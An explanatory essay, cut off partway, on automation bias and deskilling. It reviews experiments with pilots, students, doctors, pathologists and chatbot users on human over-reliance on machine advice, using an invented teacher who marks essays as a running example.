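# Automation bias and the erosion of human judgement when machines evaluate and decide

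## Two questions about trusting machines to judge

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit computers. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it was already a worry in automated industrial plants in the early 1980s. They are separate problems, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. In public debate about artificial intelligence, though, they tend to merge into a single complaint that people rely on the machine and stop thinking.

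Automation bias can do serious harm even without artificial intelligence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run its local branches. Despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong, its users accepted its errors and found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher of the scandal who blames a gross failure of management, so how much of this was automation bias is open to argument.

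### An invented case

Anna, a hypothetical English teacher with twenty years' experience, marks exam essays out of 20. Her school buys software that scores each essay before she opens it and shows the score at the top of her screen. It gives a 14 to an essay that is long, well spelled and well organised, but answers the wrong question. Anna would have noticed this by the second page and given the essay a 9 if she hadn't seen the score. Instead, she reads faster, mistakes a strange turn in the argument for subtlety, and gives it a 13.

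Three years later the school drops the software and Anna marks a pile of essays alone. She gives the same essay different marks a week apart. She also fails again to notice that an essay answers the wrong question, this time without being misled by a number on the screen.

On that first afternoon, Anna gave too much weight to the machine's score, given that the essay in front of her contradicted it. This is an example of the deference claim, that people defer to machine verdicts more than they should. What happened three years later illustrates the skill claim, that handing judgement over to machines makes people worse at judging.

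Either claim can be true while the other is false. If Anna had not seen the number on the first afternoon, she would have given the essay a 9. She still had the ability to judge it but didn't use it. Ability may not offer much protection, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the experiments, found that experts as well as beginners become complacent, monitoring a machine less when it has usually been reliable, and that simple practice did not overcome this.

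Now suppose that the software marks more essays correctly than Anna does, and that she knows this. She would be sensible to accept nearly all its marks, and she might never defer to it unduly. After three years she could still have lost her skill at marking. The same could happen if the school took marking away from her altogether, because she would get no practice, even though she would see no machine marks to defer to.

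### What would count as evidence

To test the deference claim, a researcher has to leave the machine in place and compare people who use a sometimes faulty aid with similar people who have no aid, on the cases the aid gets wrong. Total scores can hide the effect. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students who had a monitoring aid in a simulated flight task with students who had none. The aided students handled more events correctly, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18. Nobody took the aid away afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether the aided students had become worse at watching gauges.

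To blame the machine in particular, we also need to compare its effect with that of a human marker. A 14 written by a colleague might have moved Anna's mark just as far, because people's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, whatever its source. Psychologists call this anchoring. If a colleague's 14 and a computer's 14 move her equally, the problem is seeing any mark before she decides on her own, and automation has only made that more common.

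Testing the skill claim means comparing how well people judge after the machine has gone with how well they judged before it arrived. Suppose that Anna agrees with a panel of senior examiners on 70 essays in 100 before the software arrives, on 85 while she has it, and on 70 after it goes. The fall from 85 to 70 shows only that she has lost a useful tool, because she marks as well without it as she did at the start. A fall to 60 would suggest that her own marking had got worse, but it would need checking against colleagues who marked by hand for the same three years, in case the essays had become harder to mark.

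A new teacher who has only ever marked with the software has no earlier unaided score to compare with her current one. The risk for her is never-skilling, a failure to acquire the ability because a machine did the work during training. Detecting it requires comparing trainees who learned with the machine to trainees who learned without it, and testing both groups unaided.

### Terms

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a score or an alert but formally leaves the decision to them. Anna's software and cockpit warnings are both examples. An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its output is correct. The aid in Skitka's experiment missed six events in 100, so it was 94% reliable at announcing them. (Testing specialists also use "reliability" to mean the consistency of marks, but consistent marks can still be wrong.) The correct answer is the standard used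 to check the output, such as the true state of an engine. Essays often have no agreed correct answer, because competent markers differ. Reliance means acting on the aid's output. Over-reliance is following the aid when one should not, and under-reliance is rejecting it when one should follow it. Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer to mark written answers, based either on statistical features of the text or on a language model.

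The difficulty of establishing an essay's correct mark affects any claim about teachers and marking software. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), the educational psychologist Ellis Page reported on 138 essays that four human judges and a computer had each marked. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Page invited readers to guess which of the five judges was the computer. Combining the ratings of more markers improves reliability but doesn't make it perfect. When eight English teachers rated each of 256 essays, the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.85 for mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and only 0.72 for creativity.

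A common way round this is to treat the average of several markers as the correct mark. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) describes a later trial in which Page's program predicted the average of six judges on 300 essays with a correlation of 0.88, better than pools of two or three judges managed. That is a strong result about agreement, but markers tend to give longer essays higher scores. If all six judges give length too much weight, their average will too, and so will a program tuned to predict it.

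This makes over-reliance harder to demonstrate in a marker than in a pilot. When a pilot follows a false alarm, the gauge reading is evidence of the mistake. When Anna raises her mark from 9 to 13, somebody has to show that 9 was the better mark. That is easy in the invented case because the essay answers the wrong question, but many real disagreements between a teacher and a program involve no such clear error.

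### Where the questions come from

Page taught high school English in the early 1950s, and he told Viadero that, unlike the mathematics teachers, he had a box of papers to grade at weekends. He began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and argued for computer grading in a 1966 article, "The imminence of grading essays by computer". Davis (1965) had already critiqued three papers about the project in *Look Upon Ayodha*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation.

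Page then shelved the work for decades because students still wrote by hand and personal computers did not exist. When he revived it in the 1990s, both questions about Anna came up, though not under their present names. A student named Nicolas Wright told Viadero that he had received a high score for a grammatical essay on the dangers of an outdoor recreation club, which included rabid aardvarks and sharks in the swimming pools. Wright said any human grader would have spotted the gibberish. Page recommended that, for the time being, at least one human judge look at every essay the computer graded. This safeguard works only if the judge reads the essay with an open mind, which the deference claim puts in doubt.

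Sarah Freedman, who directed a centre for the study of writing at Berkeley, worried instead about losing the meetings where teachers who grade essays for large testing programmes argue about standards. She thought the teachers benefited a great deal from these meetings and did not want to give them up, even for something more cost-effective. Her concern would remain even if the computer scored every essay correctly.

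In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, raised an objection that depends on neither claim. He allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but still held that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

The deference claim got its name, automation bias, twenty years later. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, defined it as the errors people make when they use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, instead of checking carefully themselves. They distinguished two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as Anna did with the 14. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.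 Anna would make one if she overlooked a copied paragraph because the software raised no alert.

### Bainbridge's irony

The classic statement of the skill claim predates the term "automation bias" and concerns industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, begins with the designer of an automated plant, who may think the human operator is unreliable and inefficient and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

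Taking over from a machine requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few actions, and the output climbs smoothly to the target. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when the machine fails. The operator also needs more skill than on an ordinary shift, because the process is behaving abnormally and calls for unusual actions.

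Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that an understanding of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing the results. People retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in during an emergency cannot do that.

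Automation leaves people the rare, hard cases and takes away the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because a machine that seldom fails gives its operator little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

She also saw that the damage might not show for some time. The people who monitored the automated plants of 1983 had earlier run such plants by hand, and the new systems depended on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Similarly, a trial in which veteran teachers check a computer's essay marks provides little evidence of how well teachers will check them once they have started their careers with the software already installed.

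Operators also struggle with their other duty, watching the machine. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and operators will not watch a machine closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the plant installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Anna would be in much the same position if her school had bought the software because its marks were closer to the examiners' panel's than hers were. When she and the program disagreed, its better record would be evidence against her mark, and she would need a specific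 reason from the essay to overrule it.

This second half of the argument is more about deference than skill, but deference and loss of skill could reinforce each other. A marker who is out of practice is less able to find the specific reason that would justify overruling the machine, so she defers to it and gets even less practice. This loop is plausible, but it is an inference from Bainbridge's reasoning. Her paper draws on other people's studies of operators and attention, and contains no experiment of its own and no figure for how fast any skill fades.

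People don't always give in to the machine, either. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. In her view, an operator's job is bearable if he knows he can take over, but both very boring and very responsible if he doubts it.

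Taking over from a machine is easier in marking than in running a plant in one way, and harder in another. Bainbridge's hardest cases involve seconds or minutes, and she ended by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is hurrying them. Anna can read an essay twice, or ask a colleague. But a failing plant usually sets off an alarm, so the operator at least knows when to take over. The essay that answers the wrong question appears on Anna's screen with a 14 at the top and looks like any other.

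## Automation bias and the experiments that established it

In a cockpit, the computer often supplies the warnings, and it can fail by giving a false warning or by missing a real problem. In the early experiments on automation bias, people used a computer that failed in both ways, and researchers counted their errors.

When a computer fails to warn of a problem, the person relying on it can make an omission error. For example, an aircraft on autopilot might drift from its planned altitude without triggering an alert. The altimeter shows the drift, but the pilot is relying on the alert and does not look. A false message can lead to a commission error, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire warning, even though the engine's gauges read normal. The pilot may have disregarded the gauges or never checked them.

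Both kinds of error require evidence that contradicts the machine. If every gauge had agreed with the false fire message, shutting down the engine would still have been a mistake, but not automation bias. The evidence must also be accessible. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. A reading that a pilot could reach only by paging through menus in an emergency would not qualify.

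### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment with aided and unaided students that also appears in Skitka's NASA report. Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a simulator screen. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right, so the students had good reason to trust the gauges and map whenever the aid disagreed with them.

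Besides failing to announce six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction on six others. The aided students followed about 65% of these instructions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Only one student followed none of them, Skitka reports, and 23% followed all six. Unlike the count of missed events, these figures have no comparison group, because the unaided students received no instructions.

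The aided students did better over the whole session, although Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without an aid out-performed them. The unaided students did better only on the events that the aid got wrong. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided students made about 83 correct responses and the unaided students about 72. This lead of 11 shrank to five over all 100 events, so the aided students must have fallen behind by about six on the twelve events where the aid failed. On average, the aided students performed about as well as the aid itself, which was right on 88 events.

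People can evidently rely on a machine even when they have a low opinion of it. The students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, both at announcing events and in its instructions, when the actual figure was 94% for each.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

The undergraduates, who were earning course credit, had little at stake and, unlike professional pilots, had not been trained to distrust a single warning. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised aircraft fly simulated routes that included opportunities for both kinds of error.

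According to Aviation Today, the simulated flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

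This result is striking because the pilots broke a rule they themselves endorsed, but it does not show how many would have shut the engine down on a false report from another source. An earlier simulation, from 1992, comes closer to such a comparison. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The automated checklist therefore tripled the error rate, but about a third of the pilots who made the mistake with it might also have made it with a traditional checklist.

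Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that when researchers asked pilots to explain their decisions, the pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire. The indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because an experienced pilot knows what an engine fire should look like and may see the expected pattern instead of the actual one.

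### Why people follow a faulty machine

One explanation is that people save effort by relying on a machine that is usually right instead of checking for themselves. If this is the main cause, errors should be common when people have to look for contrary evidence, and should mostly disappear when somebody shows it to them.

Skitka tested this prediction with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, and each time Skitka stated how reliable the two sources were. Scoring a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1 gave an average of 0.01, almost neutral. Students mostly chose whichever source had the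 better stated reliability. A similar scenario about an overheating car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors fail to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and discounting it.

The conclusion is reasonable for the simulator students but less certain for pilots. No one tells a pilot in a real cockpit how reliable each source is. A pilot who overrates the computer might read the gauges carefully and still side with the computer, and Skitka's scenarios could not detect this because they supplied the correct reliabilities. The neutral average also hid a split in the aircraft scenario, where the students' scores clustered around two values, one on the computer's side and one on the gauges' side.

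Perhaps people obey computers as they obey authority figures, because they assume that the computer knows more than they do. If so, people should follow a machine even after reading the evidence against it, and those with the highest opinion of computers should make the most errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2000 paper in which Skitka's group found only a weak relationship between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. But in the group's earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to see, such beliefs strongly predicted compliance. So respect for the computer may matter mainly once people have seen the contrary evidence, while effort determines whether they see it at all.

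A third possibility is that people share responsibility with the machine and do less themselves, as they often do with each other. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as when working alone. If people treat a computer as a teammate, those who feel personally responsible should check more, and adding a second person should help less than one might hope.

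The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Simulator students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why. Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped to watch the screen while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Each partner may have left the watching to the other, or the multiplication may have distracted the co-pilots. Mosier reports that the professional pilots with a stronger inner sense of accountability for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

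In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain automation bias mainly in terms of attention. In their account, people with several things to watch give less attention to whatever the machine seems to have under control, whether or not they decide to. Errors should therefore be more common when other tasks compete for attention. The simulator students had such a task, because they had to work the joystick throughout. But the aided students were no better with the joystick than the unaided ones, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly improve their tracking. Automation bias also occurs without competing tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in people who were doing only one thing, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

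Attention can also fail after a person has looked. Mosier describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "−33", but in the active mode that entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crash shows how a display can look right to somebody who glances at it expecting it to be right. This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because nobody had given the pilots bad advice.

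These explanations can all be true at once. A pilot may skip a check to save effort, and skip it more readily because the computer seems authoritative and several other displays need watching. None of the experiments separates the causes well enough to say how much each contributes.

People sometimes follow a machine because they fear the consequences of disagreeing with it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that advises American doctors on prescribing. A doctor who departs from its recommendations risks a reputation as an "overprescriber" and even professional sanctions, and so may comply while knowing that the machine is wrong. They do not count this as automation bias, and it calls for a change in the institution rather than in the doctor's habits of checking.

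### Complacency and anchoring

Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and some writers use the words interchangeably. But complacency concerns how closely someone monitors a machine, while automation bias concerns what they decide. A person can be complacent for months without making an error if the machine keeps working. The two are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, because a person who has stopped watching will miss whatever the machine misses. A commission error can happen without complacency. For example, an alert pilot might notice a false fire message within a second and obey it at once.

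Anchoring differs in another way, because it is a matter of degree. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. For Anna, I is 9, A is 14 and F is 13, so her weight of advice is (13 − 9) / (14 − 9), or 0.8.

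The formula would give the same result if a colleague had suggested the 14, and it does not show whether changing the mark was a mistake. If the essay had been hard to judge and 12 had been a fair mark, moving some way towards the software's number would have been sensible. Anna's shift counts as automation bias because the essay plainly answered the wrong question and she relied on the software's number instead of noticing this.

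### Weak and strong bias

The definition of a commission error covers both people who never look at the gauges and people who see that the gauges contradict the computer but follow the computer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as deference, in which a person treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it is the machine's. Making the gauges more prominent might correct weak bias but would do little for somebody who has already read them.

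It is unclear whether the pilots showed weak or strong bias. They knew that other indicators existed, because the researchers had just reminded them, and they knew that a message alone was not enough. Their bias was weak if they did not check the indicators, and strong if they saw normal readings and shut the engine down anyway. The phantom memories are some evidence against strong bias, since a pilot who recalls confirming signs is not describing a decision to overrule contrary ones, but the memories may have formed afterwards to make sense of the decision. Some pilots may also have looked at the indicators and seen what they expected to see, which neither category describes well.

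Only a record of where the pilots looked and what they took in could settle the matter, but weak bias seems the best guess for most of them. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis and double-checked more, which suggests they had not handed over the judgement. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately.

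Jovchevski and colleagues use an invented loan officer to answer doubts that strong bias exists. A sceptic might object that people who drop their own view for a machine's may just have little confidence in that view, and that dropping it is rational if the machine has a good record. In the example, the officer judges, without being confident, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few gig workers, yet defers to it because it has generally been accurate. The officer ignored a specific reason to distrust the machine in this case, so low confidence is not much of an excuse. The example establishes that strong bias is possible, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

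### Doctors with faulty advice

Medical experiments are a harder test than simulator experiments, because the participants are often specialists doing something close to their daily work. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare. They retrieved 13,821 papers and kept 74, drawn from several fields. Most of the research showed that decision aids improved performance overall, but the aids also introduced new errors, which Goddard and colleagues thought researchers often failed to recognise. Pooling results, they estimated that wrong advice raised the relative risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. If doctors without an aid got 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong.

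Two later experiments suggest who is vulnerable to automation bias and how. In 2017 Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The students who made commission errors had looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice, which is consistent with weak bias. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists erroneous recommendations while they read mammograms. Accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations.

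More recently, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured in more detail how an AI's estimate influences specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. These estimates are routine but notoriously inconsistent, and they matter because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system, which was accurate on roughly half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

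The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.55 percentage points to 11.74 without a countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the clinical threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert who had originally disagreed with the AI about the threshold switched to the AI's side. These changes, apparently prompted by the AI, corrected 29 wrong answers but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones.

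Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%, and note that earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. The 560 estimates include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with, and this error could not happen in those cases. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher than 7%. The 7% is therefore not directly comparable with the result for the pilots, virtually all of whom obeyed the false fire message, because that result covers only a warning that was wrong.

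However, the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Suppose the true figure is 22%, the AI predicts 30%, and an expert estimates 24% in the first round and 27% in the second. This counts as automation bias, but people who estimate cell percentages by eye vary that much even without an AI. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so it can't show how many such changes would have happened anyway.

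The lack of such a group also weakens an argument that Jovchevski and colleagues draw from this experiment. They present the 38 changes as strong bias, arguing that the experts had already formed correct judgements and then deferred to the machine. But the experts had formed those judgements at least two weeks earlier. Rosbach and colleagues left that gap so that the first round would not carry over into the second, and any expert who had forgotten an estimate could not have been overruling it.

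Unexpectedly, time pressure from a countdown did not make these errors more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.79 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.42 without it, but there were too few for a proper statistical test. There is stronger evidence that the AI's predictions influenced the experts' estimates in general. In a model that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction, the expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

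Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving about halfway towards honest and independent advice is generally rational, so a weight of 0.44 is not a fault in itself. The experts moved less when the AI's number was poor, but they still moved towards it, which should worry a hospital.

The pathologists had to judge before they knew the truth. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct an AI's mistake after seeing what happened to the patients. The AI wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those with high and low sensitivity to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the "highly sensitive" group and only moderately effective in the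 other. In the second, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors again judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" group.

Viñas explains this partly by causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. People are prone to this even when no computer is involved. The AI also recommended more doses for patients it had labelled highly sensitive, so the doctors may have seen treatment and recovery together more often in that group, which alone could have made the treatment look more effective there. The experiments suggest that people can keep believing a wrong label despite evidence that ought to refute it, but they are less informative about whether the doctors believed the label because it came from an AI.

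### Where expertise protected people

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under five years, five to ten, ten to fifteen, and over fifteen), or about 0.18 from the lowest group to the highest. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain. Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement, since a pathologist who discounts the AI's bad estimates may also discount its good ones.

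Experts who were more confident when judging alone relied on the AI somewhat less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. The AI also raised confidence overall, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Doctors' reported confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they are thinking independently.

In the mammography experiment, more experienced radiologists were less likely to follow the AI, but their accuracy still fell. Expertise helped the pilots even less. Nearly all of them obeyed the false fire warning, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. According to DHInsights, the doctors in the experiments by Viñas and colleagues did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

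Expertise may help mainly by giving people their own answer to compare with the machine's, which would partly explain these differences. A pathologist can estimate how many tumour cells are on a slide by looking at it. Medical training gave no such advantage with a fictitious disease, where the task was to compare recovery rates. Years of accurate warnings teach a pilot to expect the next one to be accurate too. This interpretation rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other respects, and none of them tested it directly.

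### Would people have followed a human adviser?

Many of these experiments cannot show whether people respond differently to a machine adviser than to a human one, because they did not test a human adviser. They compare people who have a faulty machine with people who have no adviser, or they have no comparison group. Skitka concluded from the student experiment that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts". The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the students might have depended just as much on a human lookout who called out 94 events in 100.

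How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. An airline can learn from the existing experiments whether a faulty warning system will mislead its pilots. But a hospital choosing between AI software and a second radiologist needs experiments with a human adviser to learn whether its doctors would resist a colleague's mistakes any better than the software's.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. Those expectations may not carry over into behaviour. People can also lose trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes. But Dzindolet's participants trusted their aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

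Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants played a game and decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Participants first made their own assessment of the stranger from a record of past choices. Some then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Among participants who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when the AI advised them to cooperate. The same advice from the expert had no significant effect.

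This is the best evidence here that the label "AI" can itself increase deference. It is also a clearer example of strong bias than the pathology experiment, because the participants abandoned an opinion they had only just formed. But it was a game between strangers, and more than half of these participants still refused to cooperate. It does not show that a pathologist would trust an AI over a colleague of known ability.

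Studies of weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the advice they are given, offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and another study in which people moved about 45% of the way towards advice from an algorithm. The pathologists in their own study moved 51% of the way, by a similar measure. The people, the tasks and the accuracy of the advisers all differed, so the higher figures might reflect better advice as much as greater deference. A fair test would show people the same advice on the same cases and change only its stated source, as at least one experiment with teachers has tried to do.

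## When following a machine is reasonable and when it is over-reliance

Accepting a machine's mistake does not by itself show bias. Suppose Anna only has to pass or fail each essay, and she agrees with the examiners' panel on 80 essays in 100, while the software agrees with it on 95. If she accepts every verdict from the software, she will make five mistakes instead of the 20 she makes alone. A researcher who looked only at those five essays would find that she followed the software every time, and would miss the improvement in her accuracy.

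Anna could do better still by overruling the software on exactly the five essays it gets wrong, but disagreement alone is not a reliable way to find them. If her errors are independent of the software's, the two will disagree on about 23 essays in 100. The software will be right on 19 of these and Anna on four.

### Four possible outcomes

The machine can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not:

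| | Person follows | Person does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Machine is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers usually measure the two kinds of error as rates. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, defines over-reliance as failing to detect errors in the output, and under-reliance as correcting or doubting error-free output.

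These rates classify decisions in hindsight. If Anna accepts every verdict, her over-reliance rate is 100%, even though this works better than marking without the software. An over-reliance error is evidence of poor judgement only if she had a reason to doubt the software on that essay, or could easily have found one.

The rates also don't show what people would have done without the machine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who could see an AI model's answers scored 17.4 percentage points above the baseline on questions the model got right and 5.3 points above it on questions the model got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance, and participants did adopt the model's wrong answers more often than not. But their accuracy on those questions did not fall, and some asymmetry is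 expected because any useful adviser helps more when it is right.

### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both the help and the harm against people working unaided. They ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and main analyses fixed in advance, on a total of 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that seems obvious is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £11 together and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, many people will say that the pen costs £1, when it actually costs 50p.

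Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, along with a short rationale.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 had access to it and answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include the nearly half of questions on which they never opened the chat. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

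The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%. Participants both consulted and followed the chatbot on about 42% of all the questions on which it was set to be wrong. Many people also reach the same wrong answer by themselves, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it.

Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some increase was justified, because their average accuracy rose to about 51% even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. But participants who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident, so they had probably not noticed how often it was wrong.

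Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but keeps control of the whole. Across the three studies, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases participants overruled it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% they rejected its answer but were still wrong.

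The data don't fully support these labels, because the experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they had thought about them. Someone who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Trusting the chatbot was not obviously foolish, since nobody had told the participants that it would be wrong half the time, and they may have had good experiences with chatbots before. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

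### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people defer more when they are in a hurry. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had no limit. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one question, which was placed at random and served as a baseline. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline question and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the questions with the chatbot.

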